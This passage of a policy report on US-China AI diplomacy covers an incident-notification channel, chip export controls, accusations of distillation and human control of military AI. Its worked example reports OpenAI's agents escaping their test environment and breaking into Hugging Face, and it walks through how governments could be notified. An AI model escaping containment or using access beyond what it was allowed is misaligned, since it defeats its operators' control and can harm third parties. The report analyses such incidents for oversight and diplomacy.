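| Definition | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents"; Bessent added that they must be serious |
| Threshold | Nothing |
| Staff on duty | Nothing |
| Message format | Nothing beyond Bessent's statement that warnings should be prompt |
| Authentication | Nothing in either September text |
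| What follows an alert | Nothing |

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, above all the keys and the location of the equipment. But companies in both countries have to know the definition and the threshold so that their thousands of engineers can follow the rule.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two months before the agreement. The case is useful because it was a real loss of control at a leading company, and it is not obvious that Beijing needed to hear about it. The timeline below assumes the channel was already working, and its hours are invented to show where time would be spent.

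| Hour | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agents find a way out of their test environment | Possibly nobody |
| 5 | The agents are inside Hugging Face. Its engineers see an intruder but cannot identify it | Hugging Face |
| 9 | The engineers trace the traffic to OpenAI and telephone the company | Both companies |
| 10 | OpenAI stops the agents and begins to check what they did | Both companies |
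| 14 | OpenAI's lawyers agree to inform a federal agency | American officials |
| 16 | A duty officer applies the threshold and sends a notice to Beijing | Both governments |
| 40 | A second notice says which files, if any, the agents altered | Both governments |

In this version, the governments use only two of the first sixteen hours and the companies use the rest. A faster link between Washington and Beijing would not shorten the companies' part, but domestic rules might. A California law of 2025 gave large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it put lives in imminent danger. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 are much stricter about serious cybersecurity incidents, giving operators of critical infrastructure one hour and most other companies four. If notices through the channel follow the same timing, Beijing could be ready to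 send one on the same day and Washington two weeks later.

The break-in would have required an ordinary notice, not an urgent one, because the answer to two of the four questions above is yes. The agents were clearly outside their operator's control. The damage could also have crossed borders, because developers worldwide download models from Hugging Face and many Chinese companies publish theirs there. An intruder who altered a popular model could have spread the altered version to both countries within hours. But lives were probably not at risk, and Beijing had no reason to think that an American company's agents inside a largely American platform were an attack on China.

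The first notice might have read like this:

> This is an initial notice. At 06:00 UTC today, AI agents in a test at an American company left their test environment, and they later entered a platform that hosts AI models. No government directed this. The company stopped the agents at 16:00 UTC. We do not yet know whether they altered any files. Organisations that downloaded models from the platform between those times should check them before use. We have high confidence about the source and low confidence about the extent of the damage. We will send the next update within 24 hours.

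The best reason for sending the message is that it gives Chinese engineers something to act on. It omits how the agents escaped, which model they ran on, and what weakness they used at Hugging Face. It also omits the companies' names, although a well-informed reader in Beijing could guess them.

The channel would have mattered far more if the agents had broken into ModelScope, a similar platform run by the Chinese company Alibaba. At hour 5, Alibaba's engineers would have seen a skilled intruder coming from American computers, and Chinese intelligence officers would reasonably have suspected the National Security Agency. No American official could have corrected them for the next nine hours, because none would have known about the attack. The fastest useful message would then have been a question from Beijing about whether Washington recognised the attack. The form should therefore allow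 governments to send questions as well as warnings.

### When a warning is worth its cost

A government that warns a rival about an AI incident reveals that something has gone wrong, and perhaps how. A short calculation shows when the government would still gain by sending the warning. The numbers are illustrative, and officials could only guess at the real values.

Suppose the rival has a chance *d* of noticing the incident without a warning. If it notices, it has a 4 percent chance (*p*) of mistaking the incident for an attack and retaliating, at a cost of $50 billion (*L*). If the government sends a warning, the rival is certain to know about the incident, but the chance of retaliation falls to 1 percent (*q*). The warning also reveals a weakness, and the rival's use of that knowledge costs the sender $500 million (*C*).

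Staying silent has an expected cost of *d* × *p* × *L*, or *d* × $2 billion. Sending the warning costs *q* × *L* + *C*, or $500 million plus $500 million, which is $1 billion. So the government gains by sending it only if *d*, the chance that the rival notices anyway, is above 50 percent.

By this calculation, a self-interested government would not report an incident that is likely to stay secret. If an agent has been inside a foreign ministry's network for a week and the chance of discovery is 20 percent, silence has an expected cost of $400 million, while reporting costs $1 billion.

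Two changes to the channel's design would help. A form limited to what the receiver needs would reveal less, and might cut *C* to $100 million. The governments could also raise the cost of silence. If discovering a concealed incident made a rival trust the silent government less from then on, and this cost the silent government $1 billion (*S*), silence would cost *d* × (*p* × *L* + *S*).

| Case | Chance of discovery above which a warning pays |
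|---|---|
| Detailed warning, no penalty for silence | 50 percent |
| Short warning, no penalty for silence | 30 percent |
| Detailed warning, penalty for silence | 33 percent |
| Short warning, penalty for silence | 20 percent |

The model leaves out some benefits of honesty, such as the chance that the other country's engineers help stop the damage. It also assumes that a warning calms the receiver. If relations are so bad that the rival treats a warning as a confession, *q* could be higher than *p*, and the sender would do better to keep quiet. That is one reason to start using the channel for minor incidents while relations are fairly good.

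The estimates would be different for the break-in at Hugging Face, a largely American platform. China was very unlikely to retaliate for it, so preventing retaliation was almost no reason to send a notice. But a short notice would also have had little downside, because the public was likely to hear about the break-in anyway. The reasons to send one would have been to protect Chinese users and to show Beijing that Washington reports its own failures.

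### False alarms, silence and deception

False alarms can do direct harm. A warning prompted by a faulty sensor, for example, could cause a blackout by leading a Chinese electricity company to disconnect its control systems. Frequent false alarms also do harm over time, because a duty officer who has read thirty empty alerts will not hurry over the next one. Senders can reduce both problems by stating how confident they are and correcting mistakes quickly. The governments would also have to treat corrections as routine, not as grounds for complaint at the next summit. Kwan Yee Ng's idea of a "no-blame hotline" would help with this. The dialogue could review the alerts once a year and adjust the threshold if there had been too many or none.

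A channel with no alerts is harder to interpret. There may have been no incident, a company may have hidden one from its own government, or the government may have hidden it from its rival. The International Health Regulations address this problem by letting the World Health Organization (WHO) ask a government about a report from another source, and the government must reply within 24 hours. An AI channel could include the same right to ask, though it would not guarantee an answer. The WHO asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on January 1, 2020, and Chinese officials provided information on January 3. But the government that asked would at least know that an answer was late, and it could take precautions while it waited.

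Sceptics in Washington are likely to object most strongly that a government could pass off a deliberate attack as a runaway AI agent, and they are right that the channel cannot prevent this. The receiver's best protection is to ask for details it can compare with its own records, such as the internet addresses the agent used and the time engineers stopped it. A match would show that the sender knows a good deal about the agent and could stop it, but not that the attack was an accident, since a government that launched an attack could also stop it on schedule. To establish that it was an accident, the receiver would need its own intelligence or long experience of honest warnings.

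A false warning could also be meant to trick the receiver into switching off something valuable. Officials can guard against this by treating a warning as a reason to investigate and waiting for evidence from their own networks before taking any step that would be disruptive or hard to undo.

A clever rival might send a true warning just to see how the receiver reacts. If Washington reports that an AI agent may have entered a Chinese network and Beijing replies that it removed the agent on Tuesday, Washington learns how well Beijing monitors that network. The safest acknowledgement confirms receipt and names a contact, leaving engineers to decide later how much more to disclose.

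## Chip controls and distillation: the disputes that run beside the talks

On November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, an American rule took effect that limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent from data centres abroad. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks with Beijing, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. American officials see no contradiction between the rule and the talks, because they treat chips as a national security matter and AI accidents as a problem the two countries share. Chinese officials have wanted to discuss chips since Geneva. They also reject the American accusation that Chinese companies built their models by copying American ones.

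### How the chip controls work

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell China the chips that train and run the most capable AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security mainly uses a chip's speed to decide whether to control it. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips reach about 36,000. The rules also cover chips from Taiwanese factories, because those factories use American technology.

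Other controls cover the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML has been unable to sell China its most advanced machines since 2019, and the restrictions grew in 2023 to cover some older ones. According to Asia Times, Chinese companies responded by buying second-hand machines, importing Nvidia chips through smugglers and shell companies, and training models in Southeast Asian data centres.

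The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that Washington wants to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier models, "for military and civilian purposes". That aim is broader than Sullivan suggested in 2024, when he said the restrictions were not about holding anybody back, and much closer to how Beijing sees them.

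### Licensed sales of the H200

Trump loosened the controls before he tightened them. After he met Xi in late 2025, he said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. Until then the bureau had presumed that it would refuse such sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption in January with a case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, which lets in the H200 but not Blackwell. The exporter has to show, among other things, that:

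- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own chips;
- its sales of the chip to China will not exceed half of its sales in the United States;
- the buyer screens anyone who will use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave.

If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, for example, it could sell up to 500,000 to China. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and the U.S. government collects a 25 percent tariff on them.

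Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing held up the imports. It cleared the first deliveries only in August, case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company was allowed perhaps 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why.

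### The November rule and the bills in Congress

Chinese companies can often rent chips that they cannot buy. The November rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows the centre will provide companies based in China with more than 12 million units of TPP. That is the combined power of about 760 H200s. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of similar speed to train its V3 model in 2024. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. Data centres already above the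 limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

Suppliers now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies that file monthly reports are exempt. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, which partly supports the American claim that the controls are not aimed at ordinary business. But it does not exempt a Chinese hospital that wants to train a large model.

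Congress wants to go further, and in early December lawmakers put three bills into the House's final version of the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The Chip Security Act is meant to make exported chips easier to trace, and the Match Act targets sales of chipmaking machines by companies such as ASML. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure. Beijing denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

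### Why Beijing keeps raising the subject

Chinese officials raise chip controls because the controls limit what Chinese laboratories can do. With fewer chips, a laboratory runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers, and its engineers spend time working around the shortage. Risk talks are also one of the few official meetings where Americans have to listen to complaints about the controls.

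Some Chinese commentators expect complaining to achieve nothing. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong quoted by Asia Times, predicted in July that the talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no movement on access to technology. A Global Times commentary the same month said Washington no longer expected to eliminate China as a competitor and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible. Many supporters of the controls describe their aim in similar terms.

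The chips in Hong Kong complicate the complaint, because a government whose companies are short of computing power would not normally leave 600,000 processors in storage. The most likely explanation is that Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, even if that has drawbacks, because Washington could cut off the American ones again. In *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026), Harding, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites a report that the Boeing deal ran into trouble for a similar reason: Beijing feared depending on support that Washington might later restrict. If this explanation is right, Beijing wants a promise that the controls will not return, which no president can reliably give while Congress is writing controls of its own.

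### Trading chips for safety

Under a "chips for safety" deal, Chinese developers might have to test whether each model could help with biological weapons and delay publishing any that failed. In return, Washington might license a fixed number of better chips each year. Neither government has published such an offer.

Singer would reject any deal of this kind and thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. Harding, who is more hawkish, agrees about the chip controls and urges Trump to refuse any agreement that weakens them. He doubts that guardrails would constrain Beijing if nobody can enforce or verify them.

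Enforcement is the hardest problem with the trade. Washington can count the chips it sends, but it cannot easily tell whether a Chinese laboratory tested a model honestly or only completed the paperwork. The chips will also work for years, so if Beijing broke its promise in the second year, it would still have the chips from the first. The deal might also increase the danger it was supposed to reduce, since a laboratory with more chips can build a more capable model sooner.

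The case for linking the subjects is stronger than these objections suggest, because Washington already bargains with its export controls. Trump allowed H200 sales after a summit with Xi, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department suspended its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies as part of a trade truce. If Washington is going to relax the controls for the sake of trade, it might as well get safer models in return as well.

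The Commerce Department could also use chip licences to make the promises easier to enforce. Under the January rule, Washington already licenses chip sales in return for assurances about who uses the chips, but not about what the resulting models can do. The department could add a condition that the buyer test its largest models for dangerous abilities and let an outside laboratory repeat the tests, and then release the chips in instalments. A company with a licence for 50,000 chips, delivered at 5,000 a month, would lose 35,000 if it broke the condition after the third delivery. After the ninth it would lose only 5,000, so the arrangement would work only if the company expected further licences.

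But China would have to want what the United States offered, and it no longer seems to want the H200. Its government is keeping H200s in a warehouse, so it is unlikely to accept American conditions on its laboratories to get more. Blackwell chips might tempt it, but they would also help China's military most, and the AI Overwatch Act would forbid the sale. So Singer is right to reject the trade in 2026, though China's weak demand for the chips Washington is willing to sell is as good a reason as any he gives.

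Harding quotes an estimate that China's AI industry will stop being short of computing power within 24 to 36 months. An advocate of the trade would conclude that Washington should use its leverage before then. McGuire, who wants tighter controls and a limited dialogue, would presumably use that time to extend the American lead. The choice depends mostly on whether one thinks Beijing would keep a safety promise after it no longer needed the chips.

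Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, makes the much smaller request that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Washington would lose very little by agreeing, since a sound rule is usually still sound a month later. But with a summit every few months, there could always be a reason to wait.

### The accusation of copying

Distillation offers a way around the chip controls. A developer sends a rival's model a huge number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include worked reasoning, the new model can also learn some of the method. The developer still needs chips, but it gets some of the benefit of the far larger number its rival used.

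In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* describes the memo as one of several moves by China hawks in the administration to undercut the case for better relations before the May summit.

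The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which surprised Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models. On July 21, Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones, Asia Times reported. He also raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. According to Xiao's summary, China's Commerce Ministry responded that such proposals reflected double standards and "AI hegemonism".

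On September 8, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. The two governments had already argued about the practice in private. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in July, Reuters reported in November in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

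Chinese critics are right that distillation is standard practice. Developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the technique itself is not illegal. Critics can also point out that American companies trained their models on millions of books and web pages without asking the authors. American copyright law generally does not protect text that a machine wrote by itself, so a company has to rely mainly on its terms of service if a rival trains on its model's answers.

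But this defence does not cover the use of thousands of false accounts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build a competitor, and a customer who hides its identity to get round those terms commits fraud, even if distillation is an ordinary technique. Beijing would have a stronger case if it defended distillation and condemned the false accounts.

It is less clear how much Chinese companies owe to distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Asia Times also credits two methods of saving computing power, including one in which a model passes each question to only a few of its specialised parts. Chinese engineers have published a good deal of original work on such methods, which is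 hard to reconcile with the idea that they mostly copy. The official's claim would be easier to assess if the agencies published their evidence, but doing so might show copiers how to avoid detection.

Distillation also raises a safety problem, which the dispute over theft tends to obscure. A model trained on another model's useful answers may not learn when to refuse, so it can gain much of the original's skill with few of its safeguards. Officials could discuss how to test for missing safeguards without settling whether one developer copied another. A Chinese delegate might still hesitate, because admitting that a model needs such a test comes close to admitting that it was distilled.

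### Restrictions on each other's AI products

Each government has also begun to treat the other's AI products as a security threat. In 2025 the Commerce Department and the Navy told their staff not to use DeepSeek. The Trump administration has since restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and of connected power inverters, which link solar panels to the grid, and officials have considered security reviews of Chinese AI models, according to Xiao.

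China has taken similar steps. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in a chip that Washington had just allowed the company to sell again. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. In 2026 China's national database of software flaws listed Claude as having a backdoor vulnerability, and Alibaba banned its employees from using the model.

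Some of these worries are reasonable. An inverter that someone abroad can switch off endangers a power grid, and an AI agent with access to a company's files is dangerous if its maker can give it secret instructions. But an accidental flaw and a deliberate backdoor can look the same to the engineer who finds one. If Beijing used the incident channel to report a serious flaw in Claude, officials in Washington might suspect Beijing of trying to help Alibaba sell its own models. They would have to check the technical details, as with any other alert.

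### Whether the disputes have held up the talks

The talks have mostly not stalled after new chip restrictions or accusations of copying, which suggests that these disputes are not a serious obstacle.

| American move | What happened next in the talks |
|---|---|
| April 2026: the Kratsios memo | Mid-May: Trump and Xi agree to open a dialogue |
| July 21: Bessent's remarks on copying | July 23: Trump says he will discuss AI with Xi in September |
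| September 8: the advisory on six companies | September 20: AI session in New York. September 25: agreement on the dialogue and the incident channel |
| November 16: the remote-access rule | November 19: the Shenzhen summit. No public sign of the promised November exchange |

The agreement on the incident channel came 17 days after American agencies accused some of China's best-known companies of theft. Beijing could easily have cancelled the New York session but did not. It has often responded to disputes over Taiwan by refusing contact, but in disputes over technology it has tended to retaliate through trade. During the 2025 trade war it cut off exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and that did far more harm than skipping a meeting would have.

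There is only weak evidence that the disputes over chips and distillation delayed the talks over the summer. Bessent had expected talks by mid-July, and they began in September. The chip bills and the argument over Kimi K3 may have made planning harder in July, but the schedule was probably slipping already.

The timing looks most suspicious in November, when Washington issued the rule six days after Bessent spoke warmly of shared responsibility, and the exchange that both governments had promised for that month seems not to have happened. In September, Xiao had warned against exactly this timing. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs among the strains on the détente. But neither government had announced a date for the exchange before the rule came out, so there may have been nothing to cancel.

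Domestic politics explains the timing of the rule better than any plan to put pressure on Xi. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Congress was preparing to question how the administration had enforced its controls, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. American officials said Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia with Xi (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Chinese officials had no reason to care about any of this, and saw a new restriction introduced in the same week that Trump arrived.

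There is more reason to think the disputes have narrowed the talks. Washington wants to know how Chinese developers test their models, and the people who could explain it work for companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. An American official might need legal advice before meeting engineers whom three agencies have accused of theft, and the engineers might fear that anything they said about their training methods would end up in a sanctions file. Both sides therefore have a reason to send diplomats instead, even though diplomats were of little use in Geneva.

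The disputes also make it harder to discuss computing power, which may one day be the most practical thing to verify. If the two countries agreed to limit the training of dangerous models, inspectors would probably need to know where large numbers of chips were and how much computing they were doing. Engineers could build tools for that now, but Washington wants to trace chips to keep them out of China. After the scare over backdoors, Chinese officials are unlikely to welcome a chip that reports its own location.

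## Human control of nuclear and military decisions: Lima 2024 and Shenzhen 2026

On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the statement in their summaries of the meeting. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and agreed that humans must take part in any major military action. The public wording of this broader commitment comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day.

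### The sentence from Lima

In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024). They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the official Chinese summary also included the point about nuclear weapons.

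Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to The American Presidency Project. The United States Institute of Peace described it as a first for China. The United States had said much the same on its own in its 2022 nuclear policy review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar declaration that year.

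American officials got the Lima statement while China was refusing to discuss its nuclear weapons. The two governments had held a rare round of arms-control talks in November 2023, but Beijing suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the ground that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). It therefore had little interest in a limit on warheads or in inspections that would show where they were.

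A statement on human control did not require China to count anything or admit inspectors. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French declaration, and Xi matched it six months later.

The suspension of arms-control talks may even have helped the two leaders agree on human control of nuclear decisions. Xi could show that he took nuclear danger seriously without making concessions on the size of his arsenal, and Biden could leave his last meeting with Xi with something new. The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, singled out the nuclear sentence as the one notable development in a White House readout that largely repeated the previous year's.

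### What the sentence leaves out

The Lima sentence covers "the decision" to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 American policy also covers the actions that inform that decision. The difference matters because a leader relies on information from other people and machines to decide.

#### Early warning

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the system.

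An AI system might avoid that mistake but make others. Suppose it detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 100,000. Over 100,000 days, the system would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so each alarm would have only about a 1 percent chance of being real. A president who has heard that the system catches 99 percent of attacks, and who has ten minutes to decide, might well order a launch, and this would still meet the Lima sentence's requirement that a human make the decision.

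Better sensors and software could also reduce false alarms and give leaders more time, so it would be a mistake to ban AI from early warning altogether. But Chinese leaders are getting less time to decide whether to launch. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before any enemy warhead lands.

#### Advice to commanders

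People under pressure tend to accept a machine's recommendation. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado aircraft as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A human approved the shot, but the classification was the machine's error and the main reason for the crew's confidence. An AI system that drafts options for a president could have the same effect if it leaves out the option of waiting.

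#### Conventional weapons

The Lima sentence does not cover conventional weapons, although they could start a nuclear crisis. Suppose American AI-guided drones destroy a Chinese radar station during a fight over Taiwan. If the station was also used to detect nuclear missiles, Chinese leaders might fear that the Americans had destroyed it to prepare for a nuclear strike. People would still make every decision about nuclear weapons, but they would be frightened and short of information.

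The White House readout calls for prudence in other military uses of AI but does not rule out any specific use. It also describes no way for either government to check what the other does.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Bessent spoke to CNBC on November 20, after flying home, and Reuters quoted three versions of the commitment:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
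- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version, taken literally, is impossible. American and Chinese warships both carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly, and neither navy is going to remove them. The second version allows those guns but seems to require a human throughout a major action. The third requires one only at the start, so a general could satisfy it by ordering a thousand drones into battle and letting them choose their own targets for a week.

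All three versions are also weaker than the Lima sentence in that Bessent spoke of humans being "involved", while the leaders in Lima spoke of human "control". Involvement could mean only that a junior officer presses a button whenever a screen prompts him to.

An officer who wanted to obey the commitment would need to know which version Trump and Xi had in mind and what counts as "major". Bessent presumably meant something sensible, and it would be unfair to read a television interview like a treaty.

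### Whether it exists in writing

As far as the public record shows, the commitment is oral. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. Its only passage on AI reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

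The Chinese text presents that as Xi's opinion. In the same account, Xinhua writes that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so its writers distinguished agreements from remarks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry's account describes Trump as calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but mentions no specific safety mechanism.

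The White House published a fact sheet about the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), on November 20. It gives only Washington's account, whereas in Lima each government told its own public the same thing in its readout.

Trump's description was looser than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails on AI but had not discussed how to define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

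China's silence has several possible explanations. Xi may have agreed in general terms, and Bessent may have made the exchange sound firmer than it was. Chinese officials may have thought that the armed forces needed to approve a promise about military operations before it was published. Or they may prefer the broader phrase, which Xi had already used at the White House in September, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. None of this shows that Bessent was wrong. But the two governments had published matching passages on the AI dialogue and the incident channel two months earlier, so they could put an agreement in writing when they wanted to.

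Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day. Croucher (2026) quotes and mocks it line by line in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. The declaration reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gives no date, venue or agenda. Its sentences on nuclear war and nuclear risk don't mention human control, although a clause on it would have fitted easily there and would have brought in Russia.

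### Two ideas of human control at one summit

Earlier on November 19, Trump had promised Asian and Pacific leaders that he would block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to watch some bad elements. Xi wanted coordination on safety and had called in July for shared rules and technical standards. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) noted the contrast between the two positions.

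The military commitment is nevertheless compatible with Trump's position, because telling his own generals to keep a person in charge does not regulate a company or give an international body any power. Bessent made a similar point when he said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Trump could accept a limit on his own armed forces more easily than a limit on what Anthropic or OpenAI may build.

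But when Xi says that AI must remain under human control, he seems to mean that people should always be able to direct it and stop it, in a bank as much as on a battlefield, whereas Bessent was describing who authorises an attack. The Chinese phrase covers an AI system that escapes from a laboratory. The American one does not, because it concerns only decisions to attack. Neither covers a massacre that an obedient system carries out on a general's orders, since a human was involved from the start.

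If officials use the same words for both ideas, they may believe they agree when they do not. The AI dialogue would be a good place to clarify the difference, although finance and trade officials run it.

### The multilateral record

Both governments have said in larger meetings that humans should remain responsible for the use of force, but they have been much less willing to accept the same text.

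Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that killed indiscriminately and that nobody could switch off once they had started. The United States has opposed a new treaty and argued that existing law is enough. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders free to decide what is appropriate.

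In 2023 the State Department launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, though China has not. The first draft included human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out.

The two governments have also attended a series of summits on military AI, which began in The Hague in February 2023. Both endorsed the first summit's undemanding call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including that of the United States, endorsed a more detailed document that stressed human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, but two months later in Lima, Xi affirmed a narrower version of the same idea. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final declaration. Neither the United States nor China signed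 it.

American officials have become warier too. In late 2025 the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. A government can reasonably object to a resolution's wording while supporting its aim, but the United States and China now seem more comfortable promising human control of nuclear decisions to each other than to everyone else. A bilateral statement attracts less pressure from countries without nuclear weapons, which tend to ask next about disarmament.

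### What would break each promise

The table applies the Lima sentence and Bessent's account to five invented cases.

| Act | Lima 2024 | Shenzhen 2026, as Bessent described it | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system launches a nuclear missile that nobody ordered | Broken | Broken | Everyone would see the launch, but outsiders could not tell whether a person had ordered it |
| A president orders a launch because an AI system wrongly reports an attack | Kept | Kept | Investigators in the president's own country |
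| An officer approves 500 targets chosen by AI in one hour | Not covered | Probably kept | The officer's own headquarters |
| A drone attacks a single truck without asking anyone | Not covered | Broken if the promise covers "any" decision, kept if it covers only "major" ones | Perhaps the enemy, by studying captured drones |
| AI agents shut down a rival's power grid without an order | Not covered | Unclear, because nobody has said whether hacking counts | The rival would see the attack but not how it began |

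The officer in the third case has about seven seconds for each target, which is too little time to think before clicking. Even so, a government could truthfully say that a human had approved every strike.

Even the Lima sentence is unclear about automatic launch systems. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders if a nuclear attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. If a country built a version without the officers, a leader who switched it on during a crisis could claim to have made the decision then, but most people would say that a machine had made it later. American and Chinese officials have not said publicly which view they take.

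### Why nobody can check

Human control is harder to verify than the number of missile silos or warheads, which satellites and inspectors can count, because it consists of software and procedures. A drone that needs an officer's approval may look the same as one that does not, and an engineer could convert one into the other overnight with a software update. To check a nuclear command system, an inspector would have to see some of a government's most secret code, and would then know how to attack the system.

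Governments can still learn something from outside about whether another country keeps humans in control of its weapons. Spies and defectors sometimes describe procedures. An enemy can also jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and if the drone goes on choosing new targets, nobody is approving them. Jamming works as a test only for some weapons, and mostly after a war has begun.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check individual attacks afterwards, using sealed records. A simplified version would work like this:

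1. For each attack, the control station stores what the operator saw, what the operator decided and when.
2. A computer turns the record into a short code, called a hash. Anyone who altered the record later would get a different code.
3. The military regularly gives the codes, but not the records, to an outside body.
4. If somebody complains about an attack, the military opens that one record, and inspectors check that it matches the code.

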